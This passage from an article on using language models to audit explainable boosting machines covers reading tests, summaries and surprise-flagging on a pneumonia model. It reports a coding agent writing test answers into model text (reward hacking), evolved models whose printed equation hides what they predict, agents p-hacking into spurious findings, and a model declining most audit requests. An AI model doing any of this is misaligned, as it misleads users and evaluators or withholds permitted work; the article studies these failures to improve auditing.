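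Many of the ten models that the researchers selected for closer study have a fixed limit on the length of their printed text, such as a maximum number of inputs or thresholds, whereas the text of an EBM grows with the data. Eight of the ten also have separate rules for display. SmartAdditive, for example, fits a straight line to each graph and computes R², the share of the graph's variation that the line reproduces. If R² is above 0.90 and the input contributes at least 1% of total importance, it prints the slope. Otherwise it prints the full table of steps, so the reader has fewer long tables to handle than if every input had one.

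### Whether the score depends on the reader

The search used only GPT-4o as the reader, so the evolved models might have been easy to read only for GPT-4o. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the questions for 41 models with GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85, so the texts that were easy for GPT-4o were mostly easy for the other two as well.

The level of the scores differed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, most of all for the EBM, whose score fell to about zero with GPT-5.4. According to the researchers, the drops often occurred because GPT-5.4 declined to answer when the text lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. They describe the printed text of the existing methods only in general terms, as tree diagrams, tables of coefficients or rankings of importance. The EBM's text apparently left out much of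 the information needed to answer the questions, since one would expect a stronger language model to read a complete graph better. The 49% therefore mostly shows that a transparent model's default text can describe it poorly, rather than how often a language model misreads a full list of intervals and values.

When GPT-5.4 answered the questions during the search, the agent favored linear models and compact trees over the hinge-based and additive models it had favored with GPT-4o. The best models from the GPT-5.4 runs scored 71% to 73%, only slightly above linear regression at 69%.

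### Models that printed the test answers

The coding agent had instructions not to write the answers to the questions into a model's text, but it did so in some models, most often in the Codex run with the highest reasoning effort. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. These models scored high on the 43 questions the agent could see and much lower on the 157 it couldn't. Singh and colleagues excluded these models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the two scores among the rest.

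When an analyst improves a prompt or a graph format by trial and error on a fixed set of questions, a change that raises the score may help only on those questions. A program can easily generate new questions from the graphs, so it makes sense to use a fresh set for the final measurement.

### When the printed equation is not the whole model

The display rules let some of the evolved models print a simple equation but predict with something more exact, and the scores don't measure this mismatch. HingeEBM first fits a set of hinges, then trains an EBM on the remaining errors if that explains enough of them. Its predictions add the two parts together, but its text leaves out the EBM. The text also reduces the hinges to a single slope per input, which is exact only above the highest threshold, and labels the result "Ridge Regression", a standard linear method that HingeEBM did not use.

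Singh and colleagues give an example that makes the difference easy to calculate. The data follows y = 2x0 + 0.5x1 + f(x2), where f has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below. HingeEBM prints

y = 1.9688x0 + 0.5194x1 + 1.5351x2 − 0.1190

At x2 = −2, with the other inputs at zero, the equation HingeEBM prints gives −3.19. The true value is −0.6, and HingeEBM's actual prediction, which includes the hidden EBM's correction, is presumably much closer to that. So a language model could read HingeEBM's text perfectly and still be wrong about its predictions by more than 2.5. A variant of SmartAdditive prints a table for x2 instead, which gives −0.38 at the same point.

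At least three more of the ten selected models have the same split, including one that predicts with large tree ensembles but displays a short equation. These models can do well on the questions because many of the questions use data that follows a simple formula, and the grading allows some error. Real data has more irregularities for the hidden part to fit.

Even SmartAdditive's rule, which keeps the model additive, can remove what an auditor is looking for. Suppose a graph's contributions have a standard deviation of 1 across 1,000 training cases and follow a straight line except in 20 cases, where they lie a full point below it. The line misses about 2% of the variation, so R² is about 0.98 and the text shows a slope. But for those 20 cases, the graph lowers the odds by a factor of 2.7 compared with the line. The model of ground movement in Christchurch had a surprising effect at 21 sites,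 and a rule like this could easily hide it.

Unlike an EBM's full list of terms, a simplified text is only an explanation of the model, so someone has to check how closely it matches the model's predictions. A simple way is to compute the outputs of the text and the model for every training case and look at the cases where they differ most. For an audit, keeping the full tables is probably better, now that they fit in context windows.

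### Gains in data analysis

The evolved models also helped agents that analyze data on their own. Singh and colleagues used BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an expert analysis. Four agents answered the questions first with standard tools and then with a package of the ten evolved models. GPT-4o graded each analysis from 1 to 10 on correctness, completeness and clarity.

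| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

Recommending the InterpretML package in the prompt raised the scores of the two Copilot agents and Codex by only 2% to 3.4%, so the printed text of the evolved models seems to have made a real difference. On a mortgage dataset, for example, HingeEBM's list of coefficients showed a small effect of gender, and the Gemini agent's score rose from 4.6 to 8.6.

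The strongest agent gained the least, and current models are even stronger, so the benefit today may be small. The language model that graded the results had also served as the reader during most of the search, and it may have rated a clear, compact text higher than an expert would.

### Tests with models of late 2026

Language models have changed a great deal since GPT-4, so error rates from older models are weak evidence about current ones. The closest recent test is *SleuthBench* (2026), by Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, including Caruana and Lengerich. The researchers copy six public datasets and plant a known pattern in each copy, such as an effect that peaks at a middle value or levels off beyond a threshold. A language model then has to find the pattern. Because the pattern is new, the model can't find it just by remembering the original dataset.

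Six language models answered the questions twice. The first time they could only run Python code on the data. The second time they also had access to stored results, including summary statistics and the graphs of a fitted EBM. The table shows the share of correct answers to the 64 questions about how inputs affect the outcome.

| Language model | Python only | Python and stored results |
|---|---|---|
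| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.8% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 65.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.4% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| All six | 41.9% | 68.0% |

The stored results clearly helped. For example, in a dataset on highway traffic, the researchers had planted a joint effect of month and temperature. With Python alone, GPT-5.6 Luna compared several measures of interaction and chose month and weather description, which has 28 categories. That pair has 336 combinations for only 1,000 rows, and sparse counts can make a pair look important by chance. With the stored results, Luna compared six of the EBM's pairwise graphs and found the right pair.

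Some of the remaining errors have causes other than misreading a graph. The language models used the stored results in only 73% of their answers, and the EBM may not have learned every planted pattern clearly. The grading could also mark a correct reading as wrong. For a peak, Jia and colleagues compute the reference answer by fitting smooth curves to the raw relationship between the input and the outcome, and accept answers within 5%. An EBM graph has steps and adjusts for the other inputs, so its highest point may be elsewhere. The 68% is best understood as the success rate of a whole analysis, and the rate for reading a single graph is probably higher. The six language models are also slightly older than the best now available.

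### Letting the language model use code

Code can do every task in the 2024 tests exactly, so there is little reason to have a language model do them without it. A model's accuracy without code can depend heavily on how the data is laid out, as *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study gave small language models the same tables written either row by row or column by column, with each column's name next to its values in the second format. The models were 42 to 54 percentage points more accurate with the row format on tall tables, and 35 to 59 points more accurate with the column format on wide ones. They kept track of items that were close together in the text and lost track of the rest. For exact retrieval, the paper recommends database queries or similar tools.

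The usual encoding of a component graph does fairly well by this standard because each value is next to its interval. Comparing a value with its lower and upper uncertainty bounds is harder because the three numbers are in separate lists, so an analyst could put them together after the same label. Ma and colleagues tested only models with about 3 billion parameters, and the effect may be much smaller in the largest models.

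Code is also useful for listing findings. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tests current models on questions about professional workbooks, where the answer is often a set of items with none missing and none extra. Even the best models score below 40%. The workbooks are much messier than a set of component graphs, but "list every graph that reverses direction" also requires a complete answer, and code that loops over the graphs will not skip one.

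However, code doesn't help a language model decide what to compute. Without the stored results, the models in *SleuthBench* found only 42% of the planted effects, even though they could run any analysis. Their accuracy was 51% when a question used statistical terms and 33% when it described the same problem in business language.

This suggests having a program compute the basic facts about each graph, including the turning points, the largest jumps and the intervals with wide bounds, and add them to the prompt. The language model then explains them. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found, in a study of loan defaults, that three language models almost always reproduced the most important inputs correctly when the prompt contained the ranking. When the models had to infer the ranking themselves, agreement was generally low.

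### What to test before relying on a reader

An analyst can build a reading test from the graphs of the model under audit. It should use the same language model, encoding and prompt as the audit itself, since each of these can change the error rate. A program can generate the questions:

- the value in every interval, including narrow ones and those with few cases;
- the largest jump, and any reversal above a stated size;
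- the total prediction for some real cases, which requires the intercept and any pairwise terms;
- a few questions that the text can't answer, to find out whether the language model declines or guesses.

Neutral feature names such as "x7" keep prior knowledge out of this test. Checking whether familiar names distort the reading requires a separate test with altered graphs. If the language model can run code during the audit, it should have the same tools in the test.

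The more claims the analyst will rely on, the more questions the test should include. If the language model answers n independent questions without error, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 10% after 30 correct answers and 1% after 300. If the language model describes the 46 pneumonia graphs with five numbers per graph, an error rate of 1% would mean about two wrong numbers, and GPT-4's rate of 15% would mean about 34. Asking 300 separate questions, with graphs of about 950 tokens, would cost less than $3 in input tokens at the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

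The statements that matter most still need checking after a good test result. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to help interpret the outputs of its additive models, then compared every interpretation with those outputs.

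## Summarizing the model and answering questions about it

A language model that has passed a reading test can also describe the whole additive model in plain words and answer questions about it. Published examples of both use the pneumonia model, and enough of that model's numbers are public to check some of GPT-4's statements.

### The GPT-4 summary of the pneumonia model

Lengerich and colleagues had GPT-4 merge its summaries of the individual graphs into an eleven-sentence, roughly 250-word description of the whole model. In GPT-4's description, age ranks first, and the risk of death rises with age, particularly after 73. Respiration rate and blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, come next, and higher values of both raise the risk. More existing diseases, lower systolic blood pressure, and very low or very high blood oxygen levels also raise it, as do both extremes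 of glucose, pH and potassium. The description also mentions considerable uncertainty about age, heart rate and albumin (a blood protein), and ends with a recommendation for caution and clinical judgment.

Bordt and colleagues reprint the summary and call everything in it entirely correct and grounded in the model, but they don't describe how they checked. An auditor could check most of it against the graphs:

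| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| Age is the most influential input | Recompute the importance scores |
| Risk rises particularly after 73 | Compare the graph's slope before and after 73 |
| Lower systolic blood pressure raises risk | Compare the low and high ends of the graph |
| Very low and very high glucose raise risk | Compare both ends with the middle |
| Age, heart rate and albumin are uncertain | Rank all inputs by the width of their bounds |
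| The predictions are "intricate and nuanced" | None |

The claim about age is probably accurate, because GPT-4 had the importance scores in its prompt. The claim about glucose is less clear, because GPT-4's list of surprising effects in the supplement includes a decline in risk at very high glucose levels. Both statements can be true if risk peaks at a high glucose level and then falls partway, but a reader of the summary alone would expect the highest values to be the most dangerous.

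The blood pressure claim is about systolic pressure, but the table of inputs that Caruana and colleagues published for the 2015 model lists diastolic pressure and not systolic. Either the two models used different inputs or one of the labels is wrong. GPT-4 could not have noticed this from the graphs, but an auditor should find out which it is before judging whether the effect makes medical sense.

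The summary's omissions matter more than any of these claims. Of the 46 inputs in the 2015 table, 18 are measurements or counts, and the other 28 are mostly yes/no facts, such as whether the patient has cancer or came from a nursing home. GPT-4's summary names eleven inputs, all measurements or counts. It therefore leaves out asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain, the three conditions that lowered the predicted risk in the 2015 model. Lengerich and colleagues don't print the asthma graph from their own fit, so it is uncertain whether asthma lowered the predicted risk there too. Either way, a clinician who read only this summary would not learn that the model uses asthma.

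Some of GPT-4's sentences are too general to describe this model. It writes that certain readings can raise or lower the risk depending on their level, which is true of every graph that isn't flat, because centring gives each graph an average of zero. The two closing sentences, about a fifth of the text, would fit almost any medical model. The remark about uncertain heart rates is specific to this model but too vague to act on. An auditor would have found one sentence about the gap in recorded heart rates between 40 and 120 much more useful.

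In a later example with more numbers, on the PyPI page for TalkToEBM, GPT-4 Turbo summarizes the model of the fictional spaceship and gives contributions for several inputs. Those for the passengers' home planets match the encoded graph exactly. But the summary also includes a guess that passengers who spent heavily on room service may have been in safer parts of the ship, and it ends by emphasizing interactions between inputs, although GPT-4 Turbo was given only single-input graphs. The numbers make the summary easier to check, but they may also make the guesses look better supported than they are.

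### What a second round of summarizing loses

GPT-4's summaries of the respiration graph lose detail in two steps. In its summary of the graph alone, GPT-4 wrote that risk rises with the breathing rate and that rates above 32 breaths per minute increase the likelihood of death. This summary omits a fall in risk between 48 and 60 breaths per minute, which GPT-4 included in its list of surprising effects. The summary of the whole model also omits the threshold of 32 and keeps only the statement that higher rates raise the risk. If the fall is in the model, it lowers the predicted risk for patients who are breathing extremely fast, and an auditor would want to know about it.

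Each summarizing step was reasonable. But a short summary has to focus on the general trend, while people auditing a model are often looking for exceptions to it. The final summary is less than 1% as long as the encoded graphs, so it had to leave out nearly all the exceptions.

Research on systems that summarize long documents describes the same loss. *ConCise* (2026) analyzes a system that keeps rewriting one summary as new evidence arrives. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that rewriting a text can't add information about the original source, and the paper concludes that early facts fade with each rewrite. It proposes leaving finished conclusions unchanged and appending new ones. *MaxIM* (2026) warns that a language model trained only to keep its summaries useful for a later task may fill them with plausible but made-up details.

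TalkToEBM summarizes only twice, so the gradual loss of information in a long chain of summaries is a smaller problem here. But merging summaries can also introduce errors. *SPD-RAG* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ou and Lapata, who found that merging summaries in layers can amplify hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the source. They address this by going back to the relevant source text. For an additive model, that means adding the graphs to the final query. An analyst can also keep every graph summary unchanged as the audit record and use the short overview only as a guide to it.

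A language model can faithfully describe a whole model, but the description will be long. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained EBMs and three other kinds of model on data from a large stroke trial, with 25 inputs. GPT-6 Astra could query each model's predictions and had to write a formula that reproduced them. For the EBMs, its formulas reached an average R² of 0.990, and their log-odds differed from the model's by 0.085 on average, which is at most about two percentage points of probability. But across all the models, the formulas had a median of 128 terms. Liu and Yang describe such a formula as something to test, not something a clinician can read at a glance. GPT-4 had 250 words for a model with 46 inputs, far too few for this level of detail.

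### A 57% risk of death

Lengerich and colleagues counted GPT-4's answer of 57.2% for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient as correct, although GPT-4 had converted the age contribution of 0.29 without the intercept:

exp(0.29) / (1 + exp(0.29)) = 1.336 / 2.336 = 57.2%

The lookup and the arithmetic are right, but the answer is wrong because only a patient's total can be converted. That total includes the intercept, which can make up most of it. In an example from InterpretML's *Group Importances*, where the outcome is a number and needs no conversion, the intercept supplies about 151.9 of the predicted 188.50.

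The intercept of the pneumonia model isn't published, but the death rate that Caruana and colleagues report, 10.86%, gives a rough substitute of −2.105. Adding 0.29 gives −1.815, which converts to 14.0%. (The rounder intercept of −2.2 used earlier gives 13%.) The same calculation for the four published intervals of the age graph, with all other contributions at zero, looks like this:

| Age | Contribution | Converted alone | With the intercept |
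|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 50.5 | −0.467 | 38.5% | 7.1% |
| 77.5 to 80.5 | 0.216 | 55.4% | 13.1% |
| 81.5 to 85.5 | 0.290 | 57.2% | 14.0% |
| 88.5 to 106 | 0.503 | 62.3% | 16.8% |

GPT-4's method would give even the youngest patients a 38.5% risk of death, although fewer than 11% of all patients died. This comparison reveals the mistake, but it requires the overall death rate, which is in neither the age graph nor GPT-4's answer.

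The figures in the last column are illustrative. The true intercept is probably below −2.105, because the average prediction has to match the death rate, and patients with very high totals raise the average probability more than patients with very low totals reduce it. A patient whose other contributions are zero would then have a risk below 14%, so GPT-4's answer would be even further off.

The question is also ambiguous. "The average risk of an 82-year-old" could mean the risk of a patient whose other inputs contribute nothing, which the table estimates. More naturally, it means the average prediction for the real 82-year-olds in the data, who may have more diseases and worse laboratory results than younger patients. Calculating that average requires those patients' records and the complete model, because the age graph is not enough even with the intercept.

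GPT-3.5 answered the same question with a risk of "around 0.264", which it also gave as −0.264 in log-odds, and it took its value from an interval that ends at 81.5. Few readers would trust that answer. GPT-4's answer was less accurate, but its steps were clear and each one was correct on its own, so even the researchers accepted it.

### Five more years of age

When Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the average effect of being five years older, it compared only the intervals containing ages 80 and 85, where the contribution rises from 0.216 to 0.29. It converted these values to 53.8% and 57.2% and reported an increase of about 3.4 percentage points.

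This answer contains two mistakes. First, 0.216 converts to 55.4%, not 53.8%, so GPT-4's own method gives an increase of only 1.8 points. Second, GPT-4 again left out the intercept. With the illustrative intercept, the risk rises from 13.1% to 14.0%, an increase of 0.9 points. The same change in log-odds moves a probability about twice as far near 50% as near 14%, so leaving out the intercept exaggerates the effect of age as well as the risk itself. However, an increase of 0.074 in log-odds multiplies the odds of death by about 1.08 whatever the intercept is, provided that age doesn't also appear in a pairwise term.

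The researchers judge the answer "factually correct but incomplete". A full answer depends on what to average over. The published values rise by 0.97 in total, which is about 0.06 per five years over all ages from 18 to 106, or about 0.13 over the 38 years between 50.5 and 88.5, where the graph climbs. Weighting by the number of patients at each age would give a different result.

GPT-4 had more trouble when the researchers asked for the best straight line through the age graph. It gave y ≈ −0.558006 + 0.003896x, which is negative at every age in the data and doesn't reach zero until age 143. Checking a single point is enough to reject the line, since at age 82 it gives −0.24 where the graph has +0.29. The paper nevertheless includes it among its examples of successful conversation.

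Lengerich and colleagues recommend guiding the language model with questions that move from the parts to the whole, which makes sense for a question about a whole curve. An analyst could first ask where the graph rises, then specify the ages and weights, and then ask for the average. But this guidance would not have prevented the 57.2% error, because that question was already about a single interval.

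Newer models can take the same kind of shortcut when they can't calculate. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small neural networks, without tools, and asked it to explain what the networks compute. It became unreliable on networks with 3,457 weights. In the failed replies, it worked out the slope at one typical patient, aged 60, and applied that slope to everyone. The slope was correct for that patient but described the whole network poorly. In all 39 runs with a calculator, GPT-6 Astra recovered the relationship that the researchers had planted, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well whether the calculator returned only the network's predictions or also held the weights.

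### Which questions should go to the prediction function

Any question whose answer is a prediction, or a difference between predictions, should go to the fitted model's prediction function. InterpretML has one function that returns every term's contribution for a patient and another that sums the contributions and the intercept and converts the total to a probability. Both include any pairwise terms, which a prompt built from single-feature graphs leaves out. To find how five more years of age would change predicted risk, a short program can predict every patient's risk, add five to each age, predict again and average the differences. The result describes how the model's predictions change with age and is not an estimate of how aging affects patients.

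| Question | Where to send it |
|---|---|
| What is the general shape of this graph? | Language model, with the graph |
| What could explain the jump at 67? | Language model, as a hypothesis |
| Which graphs may reflect the same hospital practice? | Language model, with all the graphs |
| What is this patient's risk? | Prediction function |
| What is the average risk at age 82? | Prediction function, on the records of patients aged 82 |
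| Which patients are most at risk? | Prediction function, on all records |
| Which input matters most? | Importance function, with the measure stated |
| How many patients are in this interval? | Counts stored in the fitted model |

When asked who is most at risk, GPT-4 answered from the age graph and named patients over 88. This was right about the age groups, but a patient's risk also depends on other features. Being over 88 adds 0.503 to the log-odds, while a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 in the 2015 model.

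The user doesn't have to call these functions, because a language model can translate a question into code, run it and explain the result. An analyst can inspect the code afterwards. The model's instructions should also cover ambiguous questions. In the neural network study, Liu and Yang found that GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, often because the request didn't specify something, such as the reference group. When they told it to choose the most defensible option, name it and continue, it declined none of 24 requests. With that instruction, the answer to the five-year question would include the ages and patients that the average covers, so the user can see whether it is the average they wanted.

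## Asking for effects that contradict domain knowledge

An auditor can also ask a language model directly which parts of an additive model look wrong. Lengerich and colleagues added an instruction to GPT-4's system prompt, telling it to pay special attention to abnormal values and patterns and that alerting the user to them was "very important". GPT-4 then read one graph at a time and wrote at most five sentences about the most surprising aspects of each. It combined these notes into a ranked list for the whole additive model, which the researchers treat as hypotheses to investigate.

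This task depends on prior knowledge much more than reading a graph does. A few lines of code can find every place where a graph falls, but they can't determine whether a doctor would expect the fall. For the same reason, code can't score GPT-4's answers without a list of the effects that really are surprising.

The wording of the request may also affect the answers. Lengerich and colleagues asked for "the most important surprising aspects of this graph", which assumes every graph has some. Bordt and colleagues used a slightly more open Titanic prompt, asking GPT-4 to highlight any regions it may find surprising. Neither prompt includes the option of answering "none".

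### What GPT-4 flagged in the pneumonia model

GPT-4 ranked heart rate first, followed by systolic blood pressure, albumin, percentage of bands, creatinine and sodium. Bands are immature white blood cells, which the body releases during a serious infection. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The table gives GPT-4's findings and the most likely explanation for each. It leaves out blood pressure, which is discussed separately below.

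| Input | GPT-4's finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Albumin | Some values are negative | Impossible data |
| Sodium | Risk is lower than expected from 0 to 110 | Missing values stored as zero |
| Sodium | Risk peaks at 156 to 159, then falls sharply | Few patients, perhaps also treatment |
| Heart rate | Risk falls between 170 and 200 beats per minute | Few patients |
| Percentage of bands | Risk jumps between 42% and 62%, then falls partway | Severe infection, then few patients |
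| Creatinine | Risk falls above about 5, and again above about 10.4 | Treatment, then few patients |

The negative albumin values are the clearest finding, because a concentration in the blood can't be negative. They are also the easiest to find without a language model, by checking the values against a table of permitted ranges.

The sodium graph probably has a similar problem, which GPT-4 did not recognize. A healthy sodium level is between 135 and 145, and no living patient has a level of zero, so an interval that starts at zero suggests that the records use zero for missing values. Lengerich and colleagues mention that missing albumin values appear as zero in the same data. Doctors may have skipped the blood test for patients who seemed fairly well, which would explain the low risk. GPT-4 instead suggested that hospitals treat very low sodium aggressively. That is probably wrong, though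 it resembles the explanation for the asthma effect, and a clinician who believed it could look for a treatment when the cause is how the database records missing values.

GPT-4's answer about the heart-rate graph was more careful, with a caveat that the wide uncertainty bounds made the fall between 170 and 200 less certain. That fall concerns a few patients. The answer doesn't mention the gap between 40 and 120, which concerns most of them and apparently comes from normal rates entered as zero. The text that GPT-4 received contains no patient counts, so it didn't directly show that the range was empty.

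The creatinine finding has the best support. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, found the same fall in risk above 5 mg/dL in the pneumonia data. In more recent intensive care records, they found that risk was highest for patients with levels between 3 and 5. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, in which a machine does the work of the kidneys, rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. The sickest patients may therefore have done better because they received a treatment that others did not. GPT-4 had suggested aggressive care as one possible cause of the fall.

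However, GPT-4 had also suggested that there were too few patients with high levels. An analyst who believes this would smooth the graph, while one who believes the treatment explanation would leave it alone and warn doctors not to use it for treatment decisions. GPT-4 gives similar lists of possible causes for its other findings, usually some mix of data quality, confounding, overfitting and limited data. These lists are rarely wrong, but they don't help anyone decide what to check.

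Bordt and colleagues report that a clinician rated the creatinine response accurate and potentially useful. They don't describe the rating scale or how they chose the response. Even if they had picked it at random, one good rating would be little evidence about the rest. If only 5% of GPT-4's responses deserved a good rating, a random response would get one 5% of the time, so the usual 95% confidence limit excludes only rates below 5%. The creatinine response was also a favorable example, because two of the researchers had already described the pattern in *Death by Round Numbers*, the 2022 preprint of the study on round numbers.

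### A false alarm about blood pressure

GPT-4 ranked systolic blood pressure second. The graph shows that the risk of death falls as blood pressure rises, which GPT-4 called counterintuitive because high blood pressure usually indicates severe health risks.

For patients in hospital with pneumonia, the graph is what a doctor would expect. High blood pressure damages the heart and arteries over many years, but low blood pressure in a patient with a serious infection can mean that the circulation is failing, which can kill within hours. CURB-65, a severity score for pneumonia that Wei Shen Lim and colleagues published in 2003, adds a point for a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg or a diastolic pressure of 60 or less. Because the score counts both, GPT-4's objection would be wrong even if the input was diastolic pressure, as the table of inputs for the 2015 model suggests.

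GPT-4 seems to have applied a true statement about the general population to patients for whom it doesn't hold. Lengerich and colleagues corrected a similar mistake by GPT-3.5 in a footnote, pointing out that the link between very low blood pressure and death in hospital is well known. They did not comment on GPT-4's version in the ranked list.

However, the 2025 study found that in the pneumonia data, the blood pressure graph shows an abrupt jump in risk when systolic pressure drops below 80 mmHg. There is no physiological reason for a jump between 81 and 80, so the researchers suspect that hospitals followed a rule with a cutoff at 80. GPT-4 was right to flag this graph, but its explanation was wrong. A clinician who checked that explanation could dismiss the flag within seconds and never look at the jump.

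The explanation could do more harm if nobody with medical training read it. An analyst who trusted GPT-4 might "correct" the graph so that low blood pressure no longer raised the risk, and the model would lose one of its most useful warning signs.

### An ambiguous flag about albumin

Besides the negative values, GPT-4 found it surprising that the risk first increases with albumin, up to a level of about 2.1. Low albumin usually goes with poor health, so one would expect the risk to fall. Lengerich and colleagues discuss this flag as an example of how confusing the output can be, because it fits three different parts of the graph:

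- From 0 to 2.1, the increase comes mostly from the patients with missing values, whom the data places at zero.
- From 1.0 to 2.1, it comes mostly from a jump at 1.5.
- From 1.5 to 2.1, the risk rises gradually.

The right response depends on whether GPT-4 meant missing values, a jump at a round number, or a gradual rise. Missing values should be checked with whoever kept the records. A jump at a round number could point to a treatment rule. Only a gradual rise would actually contradict medical expectations. The researchers conclude that the exchange between language models and graphs should be standardized and software should verify the interpretations before a user sees them.

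A simple improvement is to require a fixed format for every flag, listing the input, the two intervals being compared, their values, and the pattern the language model expected instead. Code can check the intervals and values, and a clinician can accept or reject the expected pattern. For the blood pressure graph, that pattern would have been "risk rises with blood pressure", which a clinician would recognize as wrong without opening the graph.

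### Thirteen flags and no count

The paper's supplement has a longer list of 13 inputs that GPT-4 flagged. Nobody established how many of these flags were justified, and some are probably false alarms. GPT-4 described a sudden increase in risk at 32 breaths per minute as unexpected, but CURB-65 adds a point for 30 or more, so at most the abruptness is surprising. It also flagged a U-shaped graph for hematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells, but a U shape is reasonable because too few and too many red cells are both unhealthy. It flagged age because some age ranges were repeated, which more likely came from the encoding than from the model.

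The two lists are also inconsistent. Systolic blood pressure is second in the main list and eighth in the supplement's. The percentage of bands is fourth in the main list but missing from the supplement's, even though that list is more than twice as long. Both rankings reflect GPT-4's own judgment of importance, which apparently changed between requests.

Together, the lists name 14 inputs, all measurements. The 2015 model had only 18 inputs that were measurements or counts. If the 2023 model had about the same ones, GPT-4 flagged roughly three-quarters of them, and a clinician who checked every flag would have looked at most of the curves anyway.

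Neither list includes any of the yes/no inputs. Asthma, the best-known surprising effect in this data, is therefore missing, although an ordinary blood pressure curve came second. In the 2025 study, a history of chest pain lowers the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%, or about −0.36, −0.22 and −0.20 in log-odds. The researchers report that these effects don't depend on the type of model or the fitting method. The model that GPT-4 read was built from the same data with the same software, so it very probably contained them too. GPT-4 may have mentioned asthma in its notes on the individual graph, but the paper doesn't print them.

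### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a language model flags surprising effects:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = surprising effects flagged / all surprising effects

A clinician can use precision to judge how much of the follow-up work will be worthwhile, and an auditor can use recall to judge how complete the list is likely to be. Computing either one requires a model whose surprising effects are known in advance, which a tester can create by planting the effects.

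The tester should start with graphs that clinicians have written or approved as plausible, one for each input, and then alter some of them. Real graphs are a poor starting point because they already contain surprises that nobody has found. In an invented example, the tester plants one effect in each of 10 graphs out of 46, and the language model returns 13 flags.

| Planted effect | Planted | Correctly flagged |
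|---|---|---|
| Impossible values | 2 | 2 |
| Missing values stored as zero | 2 | 1 |
| A disease that lowers the risk | 3 | 1 |
| Risk that falls at extreme values | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |

The other seven flags are on seven of the 36 unaltered graphs, so precision is 6/13, or 46%. Overall recall is 6/10, or 60%, but recall differs between rows. The language model is good at finding impossible values but misses two of the three effects that resemble the asthma effect.

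Precision depends on how common surprising effects are. The language model flagged six of the ten planted effects and raised false alarms on 7 of the 36 clean graphs (19%). At the same rates, a real model with three surprising effects among its 46 graphs would get about 1.8 correct flags and 8.4 false ones, a precision of 18%. Recall doesn't depend on the frequency of surprising effects, but ten planted effects are too few to measure it well. Finding six out of ten is compatible with a true recall between 26% and 88%. Finding 60 out of 100 would narrow that range to between 50% and 70%.

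The scoring should also count a flag as a hit only if it names the right interval and the right direction. By that rule, the blood pressure flag is a false alarm, and the suspicious jump in that graph is a miss. A rule that checked only whether the flagged graph contains a suspicious jump would count the flag as a hit.

Directly editing the graphs tests only the language model. To test the entire audit, the tester can take real patients' inputs, use the altered graphs to simulate which patients die, and fit a new EBM to the simulated data. The new EBM may fail to learn some of the planted effects. *SleuthBench* plants patterns in data in a similar way, but it scores answers to specific questions, whereas someone auditing a model doesn't know in advance which question to ask.

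### Pressure to find something

Asking a language model for surprises makes it somewhat more likely to report them. GPT-3.5 even listed five when it had been given no additive model. Later language models are far more capable, but recent studies of data analysis suggest that such requests still influence their answers.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate for any agent was 98%. The agents could do this without making anything up, by looking through many possible analyses and reporting one that happened to look good. A language model can look through the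 many small steps in a graph in the same way.

Researchers call this p-hacking when people do it to get a publishable result. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents for it on four published political science datasets with null or nearly null results. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and that the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when a prompt described searching for a significant result as a way to report uncertainty, the agents tried one specification after another. The estimates grew most in the studies whose designs left the most room for choice.

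The surprise prompt is an honest request, but it is more like the prompt that worked than the one the agents refused. It asks for something that sounds responsible, and it leaves a lot of room to decide what counts as surprising.

Balani and Panda's own experiment is closer to auditing because some prompts pressed the model to find fault. They gave a language model fixed summaries of results, and another language model judged whether its conclusions were correct. When the summary showed a genuine effect and the prompt was neutral, none of 30 responses got the conclusion wrong. When the prompt asked for extreme skepticism and only weaknesses, 29 of 30 responses cast doubt on the effect, for reasons such as the sample size or results that looked too uniform. That prompt was much harsher than the surprise prompt, so this result doesn't predict how often GPT-4 raises false alarms. But the blood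 pressure flag is the same kind of mistake, since a language model looking for problems found one in a correct result.

In the same experiment, no framing led the language model to a wrong conclusion in any of 120 responses when the summary showed that an apparent effect disappeared after accounting for response length. Clear evidence in the prompt seems to protect against pressure, which is another reason to give the language model patient counts and the results of simple checks along with each graph.

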